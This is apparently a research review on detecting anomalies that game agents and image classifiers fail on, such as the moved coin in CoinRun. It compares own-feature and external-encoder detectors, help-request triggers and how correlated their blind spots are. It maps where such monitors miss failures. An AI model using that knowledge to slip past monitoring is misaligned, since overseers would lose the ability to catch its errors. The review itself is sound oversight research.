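Because the two inputs have the same features, they get the same score under every rule $r$, and the policy acts the same way on both. If the change requires a different action, the policy fails and the detector raises no alarm.

Training for reward does little to preserve distinctions that never affected the reward. On the CoinRun training levels, the coin is always at the wall that ends the level, so an agent that stores both positions gets no more reward than one that stores only the wall's. Classifiers are under stronger pressure to drop information. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) describes how training past the point where the training error levels off shrinks the differences between the features of images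 from the same class. The paper uses this shrinkage as a sign of feature collapse, in which distinct inputs get identical features. A game agent has no classes, so it is unclear how far this pressure applies to policies.

Discarding information also helps networks generalize. Ignoring the background colour lets a policy cope well with new colours, but a policy that ignores the coin will fail when the coin moves. Neither omission hurts performance in training, so no one can tell from the training data which one is harmless.

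The argument assumes that the features are equal, but a policy can also fail when they differ. In CoinRun, the coin's new position may change $h(x)$ while the later part of the network, $g$, ignores the change. A detector that reads $h(x)$ could then still raise an alarm, so its success depends largely on whether the agents encode the coin at all. A distance-based detector can also miss a change in the features, because its score hardly moves if they shift by less than they normally vary.

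### The wall, the coin and the texture

A small example shows what an external detector gains and what it pays. If the coordinates of a feature vector are independent, the Mahalanobis distance reduces to the squared standardized distance

$$s = \sum_j \left(\frac{h_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)^2,$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate $j$ in training. The policy encodes only the distance to the wall, with mean 5 and standard deviation 2. An external encoder also encodes the coin's offset from the wall (mean 0, standard deviation 0.5) and the texture of the background (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The wall distance is 6 in all three of these test cases.

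| What has changed | Own-feature score | External score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Coin moved by 4 | 0.25 | 64.25 |
| Texture moved by 6 | 0.25 | 36.25 |

If the coordinates are normally distributed, a false-alarm rate of 5% puts the threshold at 3.84 for the policy's single coordinate and at 7.81 for the encoder's three. The own-feature detector's score stays well below its threshold. The external detector raises an alarm for both the coin and the texture. The texture alarm is false if the policy ignores texture, but the encoder's features don't show which coordinates matter to the policy. A threshold of 50 would separate these two cases only by luck, because a texture shift of 8 scores 64.25, the same as the moved coin.

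Real encoders have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and the irrelevant ones can hide a change in the relevant ones. If we add 1,000 independent coordinates that have nothing to do with the coin, normal inputs score about 1,003 on average, and the 5% threshold rises to about 1,078. The moved coin still adds 64, which brings the average score to about 1,067. The detector then catches the moved coin only about two times in five, although the encoder represents the coin as well as before.

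### Indistinguishable features and irrelevant features

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found both problems in real image classifiers. They argue that detectors built on such classifiers don't measure what their users care about, which is whether an input comes from a different distribution. A distance in feature space shows only whether the input produces unusual features, and a flat output shows only that the classifier is uncertain which label to assign.

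In the simplest experiment, a small network reached 95% accuracy on three classes of CIFAR-10 images: airplanes, cats and trucks. It was then tested on dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, and its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The network has no dog class, so it misclassifies every dog, and each dog that the detector misses is a joint miss, meaning that both the classifier and the detector fail.

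Li and colleagues measured how much of a detector's error comes from the features themselves by training an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples of both normal and foreign features. A real detector would not have such examples for an unforeseen anomaly. They tested the oracle on four networks trained on ImageNet-1k, a large set of photographs in a thousand classes. The foreign images were surface textures; plants and animals from iNaturalist; and ImageNet-OOD, a difficult set of photographs from other ImageNet classes. If the oracle has an AUROC of 0.9 on held-out images, they count the 0.1 shortfall from a perfect score as irreducible error from indistinguishable features.

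Calling the oracle's error "irreducible" is slightly too strong. The oracle can only draw a flat boundary through feature space, while a Mahalanobis threshold draws a curved one, so a detector could in principle beat the oracle. Its error is better understood as an estimate of how much information a simple classifier can't extract from the features.

A further part of the error comes from irrelevant features, meaning directions in feature space that vary a lot but don't help separate normal images from foreign ones. To measure this part, Li and colleagues computed the main directions of variation in the normal and foreign features together and kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the Mahalanobis distance its best AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, one of the two kinds of network they tested, it closed nearly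 all of the gap to the oracle.

Nobody could make this selection in advance, because it uses the foreign images. It also doesn't transfer to other sets of foreign images. In one vision transformer, the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and iNaturalist images considerably worse. Two published methods that try to discount irrelevant directions using only normal data gave the transformers little or no improvement.

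Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap with other data. He switched off parts of document, text and image models and recorded how their features moved. Across 19 test settings, a linear reader trained with labelled anomalies separated them from normal inputs with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector fitted to normal data alone matched it. In the hardest setting, where the new class was newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the reader reached 0.88 and the detectors between 0.51 and 0.60. The paper is by a single independent researcher, but it agrees with the oracle experiments that information can be present in the features and still be of little use to a detector fitted only to normal data.

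Detectors that read only the output do no better when features overlap, because the output is computed from those features. The network's confidence can also mislead them. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell cars from trucks, and it confidently labelled dogs as trucks. A normal photograph can also look like an anomaly if it contains several objects and the classifier is unsure which one to name. Across 14 pretrained networks and the three foreign sets, a threshold on the top output probability that accepted 95% of normal images also accepted 66.5% of the foreign ones.

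### Ensembles, hybrid scores and generative models

Li and colleagues also examine the usual suggestions for repairing these detectors, including combining a score from the features with a score from the output. Adding the normalized Mahalanobis distance to the top output probability helped some models detect textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Both scores come from the same network, so neither can recover a distinction that the network's last layer has lost.

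One argument against ensembles is that disagreement between models reflects uncertainty about which model is right, and this uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate. With unlimited data it would disappear, although foreign inputs would still exist. In one experiment, a probabilistic last layer on fixed features, trained on airplanes, dogs and trucks, got worse at detecting foreign inputs as the training set grew. Its performance approached that of a single ordinary model.

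This argument is weaker for ensembles of separately trained networks, because more data of the same kind won't necessarily make them agree on inputs the data never covered. The experiment didn't test this case, since it varied only the last layer over one set of features.

Another approach trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on some images from outside its classes. This improved detection of most new classes, but the classifier lost over 10% of its accuracy on familiar classes in unfamiliar styles. Adding an "anything else" class had narrow benefits. A network trained to separate keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else, later rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.

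Generative models seem to avoid the problem, since they learn the distribution of the inputs instead of the labels. However, the odds that an input is anomalous depend on a ratio,

$$\frac{P(\text{anomalous}\mid x)}{P(\text{normal}\mid x)} \propto \frac{p(x\mid\text{anomalous})}{p(x\mid\text{normal})},$$

and a model of normal data supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues give the example of a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that captures every breed will rate a typical dog as far more anomalous than a typical cat. That is of no help to someone who wants to detect birds.

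A better density model can be a worse anomaly detector. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussian distributions to the features of an ImageNet classifier, then deliberately worsened the fit by moving the covariance matrix towards the identity. Detection of ImageNet-OOD improved with each step towards the identity. They also tested a diffusion model (a generative model that learns to remove noise from images) trained on ImageNet. It often restored noisy texture images accurately, although it had never trained on them, and it performed very poorly at detecting them as foreign.

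### How much of this applies to external detectors?

Many of these problems also affect detectors that read an independent encoder. If a frozen encoder gives the same vector to a level with the coin at the wall and a level with the coin in the middle, no score computed from that vector can tell them apart. Irrelevant features may be a bigger problem for an external detector, because a general-purpose encoder represents many things that a particular policy never needs. The criticism of generative models also applies to the normalizing flows and Gaussian mixtures that Keser and colleagues fitted to features from frozen encoders for driving scenes.

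Li and colleagues' results on model size also concern frozen encoders. The largest model they tested, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data, still had more than 5% irreducible error from indistinguishable features on ImageNet-OOD, and the best real detector fell well short of the oracle. The irreducible error fell only slowly as model size increased.

A frozen encoder such as DINOv2 can also miss changes, but for different reasons than the policy. The policy's training pushes it to ignore whatever didn't affect the reward, including the coin's position relative to the wall. DINOv2 was trained without that reward, so it may miss a coin because the coin is small, but not because the coin and the wall always appeared together in CoinRun.

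Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, provide some evidence that training a network to predict labels removes useful distinctions. They applied a nearest-neighbour score to DINOv2 without any further training, with ImageNet-1k as normal data. At a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, the detector wrongly accepted an average of 29.27% of foreign images across four sets. When they trained the same network further on ImageNet's labels, detection got worse on three of the sets and improved on the fourth. This suggests that label training made the features less suitable for detection, though it is a single comparison. They also show groups of images that the original encoder represents poorly. Their test measures whether the detector recognizes foreign images, not whether its misses coincide with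 another model's errors.

### Reading an earlier layer

An own-feature detector can read an earlier layer instead of the last one, and that layer may still hold the coin's position. Each layer is a function of the layers before it, so two inputs with the same features early in the network have the same features in every later layer, but inputs with the same features in a late layer can still differ in an earlier one.

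Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show this pattern in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-1k. When they plotted the features in two dimensions, corrupted photographs, such as blurred or noisy ones, largely overlapped with normal ones in the last layer but separated from them in layers 4 and 7. For their detector, they trained a sparse autoencoder on each of several layers. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-describes a feature vector using only a few active units. Ideally, each unit stands for one recognizable concept. The detector compares an image's active units with the average for the model's predicted class, then averages the results over the layers.

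Adding the earlier layers improved the AUROC on every foreign dataset. Across eight sets of images with new content, the detector averaged 0.924 on the transformer, against 0.894 for the best of seven older methods. On an older type of network, it led by only 0.896 to 0.893. Nearest-neighbour scores also improved with earlier layers, so the improvement did not come only from the autoencoders.

Textures and corrupted photographs stood out most in earlier layers, while artistic renderings and some unfamiliar kinds of object stood out most in the last layer. To measure how much the choice of layer matters, Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, computed the same score at every layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier and used an oracle to pick the best layer for each out-of-distribution dataset.

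| Layer or layers read | AUROC, similar classes | AUROC, very different images |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Best layer, chosen by the oracle | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| All layers, best combination without an oracle | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The oracle could also reverse the scores of the layers in which foreign images scored as more normal than normal images. The three ways of combining layers that Guglielmo and Masana tried without knowledge of the anomalies all did worse than the output alone.

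Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical about single layers. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, they tested seven families of vision model and found that an earlier layer on its own gave marginal and inconsistent gains at best. Averaging the scores of several layers helped CLIP most and hardly changed the results for transformers trained on labels. Their method may partly explain these results. They passed each layer's features through the network's final classification or projection stage, which was trained only on the last layer's features, and scored the confidence of the output. An early layer could hold the relevant information in a form that this stage can't use.

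The evidence for using earlier layers is stronger when labelled examples are available. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) compares classifiers trained on different layers with a few labelled samples from the shifted data. Across six datasets, the best earlier layer generally gave higher accuracy than the last. All this evidence comes from images, but it fits the distinction between indistinguishable and irrelevant features. Moving to an earlier layer can recover features that the last layer has made indistinguishable, but also brings back irrelevant ones. For example, a layer that still encodes the coin's position probably also encodes the background's texture.

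### Training the features to keep distances

The other reply is to change the training so that the features don't collapse in the first place. This idea was popular around 2020 among researchers who wanted a single network to estimate its own uncertainty. They required distances between features to stay roughly in proportion to distances between inputs:

$$L_1\, d(x,x') \le \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \le L_2\, d(x,x'), \qquad L_1, L_2 > 0.$$

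The lower bound rules out collapse, because two inputs a positive distance apart can't have identical features. The upper bound keeps the features of similar inputs close together, which helps the network generalize.

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced SNGP, which combines such a constraint with a last layer whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. A follow-up, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), explains that this last layer isn't enough by itself, because the features below it can still collapse. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) used a simpler score, the density of the features under one Gaussian per class. Inputs with identical features must have the same density, so when the densities of normal and foreign test images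 didn't overlap at all, the researchers could rule out collapse on those images.

Both methods use spectral normalization, which limits how far each layer's weights can stretch a vector. It works with residual layers, which add a learned correction $f(x)$ to their input $x$. If $f$ stretches distances by at most a factor $c < 1$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\lVert (x+f(x))-(x'+f(x'))\rVert \ge (1-c)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

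This guarantee weakens quickly with depth. For $c = 0.5$ and ten layers, the guaranteed distance is only about a thousandth of the original, though the actual distance may be much larger.

More recent work by Jimenez and Katzfuss suggests that the constraint may be unnecessary if the detector reads the right layer. They measure collapse as the ratio of within-class variance to total variance in the features, and count a layer as collapsed when the ratio falls below 0.2. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, spectral normalization delayed collapse until the final layer. Without it, the same network collapsed at an earlier layer, but some of its middle layers had not yet collapsed and already separated the classes well. They choose such a layer using only normal data, so they need no oracle, and fit their detector there.

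Jimenez and Katzfuss tested this on networks trained on handwritten digits, with pictures of clothing as the anomalies. For one older network without residual layers, the AUROC rose from 0.93 to 1.0. For a residual network, it was 0.99 with spectral normalization, with the middle layer, and with neither. Digits and clothes are so easy to tell apart that the result provides little evidence about subtle changes. The selection rule also checks only that *some* variation remains within each class. A layer could pass because it retains differences in texture, even if it has already lost the coin's position. They leave reinforcement learning, which is used to train game agents, to future work.

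Even features that preserve distance don't show whether the model is right. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) cites extensive earlier experiments in which feature density was not enough to tell whether a prediction was correct.

*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) warns that a distance-preserving network may still discard useful information, depending on how it measures distance. Suppose a coin covers 25 of the 4,096 pixels on a small game screen. Moving it changes about 50 pixels, while a new background can change several thousand. If a policy's features preserved pixel distances, they would change a little when the coin moved and far more when the background changed. Any detector that measured distances between those features would therefore also respond far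 more strongly to the background.

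## When game agents ask for help, which detector picks the right moments?

Most of the experiments on what features leave out used image classifiers and photographs unlike their training data. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested detectors that read the agent's own features and detectors that read an independent encoder on an agent playing CoinRun with the coin moved. At every step, the detector decides whether a more capable player chooses the next action.

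They trained a "weak" agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on ordinary levels with the coin at the far right. They trained an "expert" agent the same way on levels with the coin in a random place, to stand in for a human supervisor. The weak agent then played the shifted levels under 1,000 random seeds. Whenever the detector triggered a request for help, the expert chose the action for that one step, and the weak agent then took over again.

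The cost of a supervisor's time varies between applications, so Trinh and colleagues left it out of the reward and compared methods by their alarm rate, the share of steps on which they asked for help. If an agent earns more reward with one detector than with another at the same alarm rate, the first detector's requests are more useful. However, the expert takes over after every alarm, so these results don't give a joint miss rate.

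### Requests at the far wall

Five of the triggers read only the agent's output. The policy gives each action a raw score, called a logit, converts the logits into probabilities, and samples an action. Two triggers ask for help when the highest probability or the highest logit is low. Two more do the same with the probability or logit of the action the agent actually sampled. The fifth asks when the entropy of the probabilities is high:

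$$H(x) = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\log \pi(a\mid x).$$

Entropy is zero when one action is certain and highest when all actions are equally likely. The thresholds were percentiles of the scores on training levels.

The weak agent earned more with any of the five triggers than it did alone, even when it asked for help very rarely, and there was no significant difference between the triggers. But most of the requests came at the far-right wall, where the coin had been in training. The agent rarely asked when the coin appeared in the middle of a level, so the help usually came after the mistake.

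When the agent reaches the wall and there is no coin, its action probabilities may be flat only because they are untrained in that situation. In training, the level ended when the agent touched the coin at the wall, so it never had to act there with the level still running. This explanation is simpler than Trinh and colleagues' suggestion that the agent may realize there is no coin.

The request rates also suggest that the shift hardly affected the agent's confidence. For example, when the threshold was set to flag the least confident 20% of training steps, the agent requested help on nearly 20% of steps in the shifted levels. If the moved coin had made the agent less confident overall, the rate should have risen. This measurement is imperfect because the expert's actions also changed which screens the agent saw.

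Counting requests by step can hide how few come in time. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) show a similarly trained *CoinRun* agent that keeps jumping against the right wall with the coin behind the agent. Their levels last up to 1,000 steps. If an agent reaches the wall after 100 steps and stays there for the other 900, a detector that asks for help on 10% of steps could make all 100 requests at the wall.

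### Deep SVDD and random requests

Trinh and colleagues next tried Deep SVDD, which learns to map normal data close to a single point. They trained it on observations from the weak agent's play on ordinary levels. One version read the screen image, which makes it an external detector, and the other read the features in the agent's penultimate layer. The researchers expected both versions to give high scores to a coin in the middle of a level, since none appeared there in training.

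The version that read the policy's own features scored clearly higher than the output triggers, while the image version barely beat them. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the coin is hard to detect in a raw image because it covers far fewer pixels than the background, the ground and the monsters.

However, Trinh and colleagues also tested a baseline that requests help with a fixed probability at every step. It significantly outperformed the output triggers and did about as well as the Deep SVDD detectors. The feature version of Deep SVDD triggered requests throughout the level, and they found no correlation between these requests and the appearance of the coin, so its higher reward is not evidence that it detected the change.

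Random requests probably do well because they come early enough. Suppose the coin is within reach for 20 steps and the baseline asks on 10% of steps. The chance of at least one request in time is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

A single expert action can matter, for example by starting a jump towards the coin. A detector that makes the same number of requests but makes them all at the wall gets no help during those 20 steps. Anyone who tests a help-seeking method without this baseline could mistake the benefit of frequent help for skill in choosing when to ask.

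### Two help policies trained on the shifted levels

To find out how much room for improvement was left, Trinh and colleagues used PPO to train two help policies directly on the shifted levels, with access to the expert. At each step, a help policy picks either the weak agent's action or the expert's. One policy read the screen image and the other read the weak agent's penultimate features. Both earned far more reward than any detector, and more than the expert playing alone. They are useful only as a reference point, because nobody could train such a policy for a shift they hadn't foreseen.

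Their requests followed very different patterns:

| What the help policy reads | Requests with the coin present | Requests with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Screen image | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
| Agent's penultimate features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

Every level has a coin and ends when the agent collects it, so "absent" presumably means the coin is off the screen. The image policy asked only when the coin was in view. The feature policy mostly asked near ledges, where the agent has to decide whether to jump and how far. Many coins were on ledges, so asking there often led the agent to a coin without the policy having to detect it.

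Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representations don't capture the coin, and that this fundamentally limits any detector added to such an agent without further supervision. But a help policy can earn a high reward without detecting what has changed, as the feature policy did. Its strategy depends on where the coins are, and would presumably do worse if they were mostly on flat ground.

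### Do game agents encode the goal object?

The conclusion about the agent's representations goes further than the experiment, which shows only that one help policy's requests, based on one layer, did not depend on the coin in any obvious way. PPO selects for reward, and asking near ledges already earned a lot of it. Information about the coin could still be present in the penultimate layer in a form that is hard to use, or in an earlier layer that no detector read. The feature policy also asked about half as often with the coin in view, so its input contained something correlated with the coin, though that could just be the layout of the level around it.

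A more direct test is a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict some fact about the input from a network's features. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses probes on an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. For a feature vector $g$, the probe computes a score for each class $k$,

$$l_k = w_k^\top g,$$

and predicts the class with the highest score. For CoinRun, the classes could be "coin in view" and "no coin in view", with a separate probe for each layer. The probes would have to be trained on levels with moved coins, because on ordinary levels they could succeed by detecting the wall. Trinh and colleagues ran no such test.

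Some other evidence supports them. The agents of Langosco and colleagues have an "actor" that picks actions and a "critic" that estimates future reward. Across 950 images from different stages of a level, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The actor's behaviour is harder to interpret. Langosco and colleagues' agents did better than a policy blind to the coin, but Armstrong and colleagues compared the trained agent with a policy that moves right and jumps at random. That baseline got the coin on 55.5% of levels, against 59.1% for the trained agent. Armstrong and colleagues attributed the small gap to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck.

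But the features can contain information that an output doesn't use. Langosco and colleagues showed this indirectly by letting agents pass through the wall at the end of the level. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, yet the actor kept moving right and went through it in all 114 cases. Both outputs are computed from the same convolutional network, which processes the image, so each depends on a cue in the shared features that affects the other less. The shared features may therefore contain information about the coin even though the coin doesn't affect the critic's estimate.

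*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence that a CoinRun agent encodes the coin. They trained an agent on levels with the coin at the end and looked for recognizable features in its five convolutional layers. In the third layer, they found a direction that responds strongly to coins, along with others for buzzsaws, enemies and long walls. The critic's estimate of success once rose briefly from 95% to 98% because the network apparently mistook a yellow-brown background shape next to a wall for a coin. Features in the other layers were much harder to interpret, so information about the coin may well become mixed with other information before the penultimate layer.

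These features affect what the agent does, at least for buzzsaws. When Hilton and colleagues edited the network to remove the buzzsaw direction, the share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. The share was 32.2% when they instead made buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, so the network must have other ways of detecting them. Hilton and colleagues didn't run this test for coins. When other researchers later put the same agent on levels with a moved coin, it ignored the coin and ran to the end. Their analysis of its features on those levels was inconclusive. Coins still appeared in several features, but mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground.

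A maze agent is a clearer example of a policy that encodes its goal and still misgeneralizes. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5×5 top-right corner of the maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) placed it elsewhere and examined about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of them. Roughly halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels (grids of numbers that roughly map the maze) tracked the cheese's position.

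To check that the agent uses these channels, Mini and colleagues replaced their values with values from another maze. The agent's most likely action at the decision point changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Setting a single number in one channel to a large positive value often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze. Mini and colleagues didn't test a detector that reads these channels, but it would have a signal to detect, because cheese outside the corner produces high values at map positions where they never occurred in training.

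Unlike the CoinRun agent, the maze agent had a reason to encode its goal, because the cheese moved around within its corner during training. More variation can remove the failure. Shah and colleagues found that a CoinRun agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level pursued coins wherever they appeared in the level. Own-feature detectors may be most useful when training varies the goal enough for the policy to encode it but not enough for the policy to pursue it reliably.

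The properties of a goal that an agent encodes can be rather arbitrary. One of Langosco and colleagues' agents learned to reach a yellow line, and when given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it took the gem 89% of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces such choices to the colour channel through which an agent happens to detect its goal. An agent that relied only on the green channel, for instance, might not register a change that affected only red. By contrast, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape generally mattered more than colour for their maze agents. That result comes from the agents' choices between objects rather than from their features, but it suggests that two agents trained on similar tasks may not have the same blind spots.

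### Nineteen environments

CoinRun with a moved coin tests only one shift in one game. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) built YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control") to compare help-seeking methods more widely. They used it to test 23 methods on 19 environments: three grid puzzles, eleven Procgen games and five simulated robot-arm tasks. They trained and evaluated more than 2,600 help policies.

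The benchmark subtracts $\alpha\bar R$ from the reward for each step on which the expert acts, where $\bar R$ is the expert's average reward per step and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. If the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps, $\bar R$ is 0.1, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ the penalty is 0.05 points per step. At $\alpha = 1$, an agent that leaves every step to the expert earns about zero. The final score combines the results for several values of $\alpha$, so a method can't do well just by asking all the time.

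No method scored highest in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Random requests again did surprisingly well, beating more sophisticated methods in several environments. Scores based on the agent's output significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19. For this reason, Danesh and colleagues prefer the simpler output-based methods in many cases.

This comparison is only weak evidence about anomaly detection in general, because Deep SVDD was the only anomaly detector of its kind in the benchmark and ran with a software library's default settings. It may also have been used incorrectly. In the main text, the detector hands control to the expert when an input looks anomalous, but in an appendix it does so when the anomaly score is *below* the threshold. This is probably a writing error, but if the code matches the appendix, the detector handed over control on the most familiar inputs.

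The benchmark's shifts also differ from moving the coin. In its version of CoinRun, agents train on easy levels and are tested on hard ones. A harder level can make the agent unsure how to act, and an output-based score can detect that uncertainty. When the coin is moved, the agent runs past it with no apparent loss of confidence.

As in the CoinRun study, Danesh and colleagues trained help policies on the test tasks as a reference. In 15 of the 19 environments, the policies that could read the raw observations did better than those that read only the agent's features or action probabilities. The advantage was clearest in the Procgen games and robot tasks, but small in the grid puzzles, whose observations are simple.

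We would expect a result in this direction for an agent without memory, since its features can't contain anything about the current screen that the observation lacks. But features can still be easier to learn from in practice, so the result is informative. It shows that the agent's features often left out something useful, or at least made it harder to use.

Danesh and colleagues also asked why the ordinary methods fell so far short. When they replaced each method's candidate policies with policies trained on the test tasks, performance rose substantially in 10 environments. Choosing better among the original candidates made little difference in most cases. They conclude that a threshold on a single score is too simple a policy. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't separate two advantages of the replacement policies, which could represent more complex strategies and had trained with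 the expert on the test tasks.

### When the information is there but the detector can't use it

In CoinRun, the screen image shows the coin's position, and the help policy trained on shifted levels used it. Deep SVDD read the same images and did no better than requesting help at random. A detector that reads the image directly avoids the risk that the policy has discarded the coin's position, but it still has to learn from ordinary levels alone that the position matters.

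This is hard because a moved coin is a new combination of familiar parts. Every training level contains a coin and stretches of floor with no wall nearby, but the coin is always next to a wall. Deep SVDD trains its network to map all normal screens towards one point. The network can do this equally well without representing coins or walls at all, so the training doesn't particularly favor representing the relation between them.

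Some scoring rules are better suited to such cases. Suppose a layer has one feature for the coin and one for the wall, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in training, and a correlation of $\rho = 0.95$ because the two usually appear together. For a coin value $a$ and a wall value $b$, the Mahalanobis score is

$$s = \frac{a^2 - 2\rho ab + b^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

A coin with a wall, at $a = b = 2$, scores 4.1. A coin without a wall, at $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, scores 41. A detector that ignored the correlation and just added the squares would score the first 8 and the second 4, so the coin without a wall would look more normal. The third layer of Hilton and colleagues' agent has directions for both coins and long walls, so it might suit a detector that accounts for the correlation. Neither Trinh and colleagues nor Danesh and colleagues tried a Mahalanobis score on such a layer. In a real network,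 many other features would also vary and could hide the difference.

Another option is to give the system some unlabelled data from the new situation. Armstrong and colleagues did this with an algorithm called ACE, which compared the training images with images from 50 levels where the coin had been moved. ACE had no reward information for those levels. It produced two candidate goals, one matching reaching the end of the level and the other matching getting the coin. A person could then pick the right one by looking at two example images. After further training on that goal, the agent got the coin on 71.7% of levels, up from 59.1%. ACE is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check how it separates the two goals. It also needs images from the shifted levels before it can work, so it couldn't have warned a supervisor the first time the coin moved.

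## Are separately trained encoders really independent of the policy?

A frozen encoder such as DINOv2 has no reason to share the blind spots that CoinRun's reward created, but it may have others in common with the policy. Two networks with entirely different weights can share any of the elements below, and each could make both of them miss the same change. (A backbone is a pretrained network that another model uses as its first stage.)

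| Shared element | How both models could miss the same change |
|---|---|
| Sensor | An obstacle is outside the camera's view. |
| Training data | The photographs rarely include two similar road signs with different meanings, so neither model learns to tell them apart. |
| Objective | Both models learn to give an image and a cropped copy similar features, which can weaken information about position. |
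| Architecture | Both models divide the image into coarse patches, so a very small object hardly affects the features. |
| Pretrained backbone | The backbone leaves out a detail, and no later stage can recover it. |

### The same backbone in policy and detector

Some robot policies are built on the same encoders that anomaly detectors often use. OpenVLA, an open-source policy from 2024, processes camera images with both DINOv2 and SigLIP, an encoder trained on captioned images much as CLIP was. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, builds on a vision-language model that contains SigLIP. CLIPort, an older system, uses CLIP. The driving detectors of Keser and colleagues also use CLIP and DINOv2, so a similar detector on one of these robots could easily have the same encoder as the policy.

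How much this matters depends on whether the policy's training changes the backbone. CLIPort leaves CLIP frozen, so a detector that reads the same CLIP is an own-feature detector attached to an early stage of the policy. It can catch a change that the policy's later layers discard, but not one that CLIP discards.

OpenVLA's developers instead kept training the encoders along with the rest of the policy, so its features are no longer those of the public DINOv2. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) warns that such training can pull a robot policy's features away from the general-purpose features it started with, and that the policy can lose broad knowledge as a result. (A VLA is a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into robot movements.) The paper proposes an extra training objective that ties the policy's visual features to a fixed external encoder. This may well improve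 the policy, but it would make a detector that reads the same encoder less independent of the policy, so builders who use this objective have a good reason to choose another encoder for the detector.

### How far does different training separate the errors?

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, ran an early controlled test with 82 image classifiers. They paired the same ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet's labels, with models whose training differed from its own in small or large ways. Their main comparison used only models with 74–78% accuracy, so that differences in accuracy would not distort the results.

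They measured error inconsistency, the share of test images that exactly one of the two models classifies correctly. If the models' error rates are $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ and their error inconsistency is $d$, the share of images that both get wrong is

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = \frac{\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 - d}{2}.$$

The last column below shows how many of the ResNet-50's errors the second model also makes, calculated from this formula and the published accuracies.

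| Second model | Main difference in training | Error inconsistency | ResNet-50's errors it shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | New random seed | 0.085 | 83% |
| SimCLR | First stage without labels | 0.128 | 75% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer architecture | 0.147 | 73% |
| CLIP (small) | Captioned web images, then a classifier fitted to ImageNet | 0.169 | 66% |
| ALIGN | Captioned web images, nothing fitted to ImageNet | 0.230 | 53% |
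| *Independent errors* | | 0.36 | 24% |

Changing settings such as the learning rate separated the errors only slightly more than changing the seed did, with values between 0.085 and 0.113. Other architectures gave values between 0.103 and 0.147. Even ALIGN, the most different model, shared more than half of the ResNet-50's errors, over twice as many as would be expected if their errors were independent.

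Training on more data did not by itself make a model's errors much different from the ResNet-50's. A transformer first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger labelled collection related to ImageNet, had an inconsistency of only 0.125. ALIGN and a large version of CLIP had the two highest values, but they differed from the ResNet-50 in data, objective and how they choose a label, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered most.

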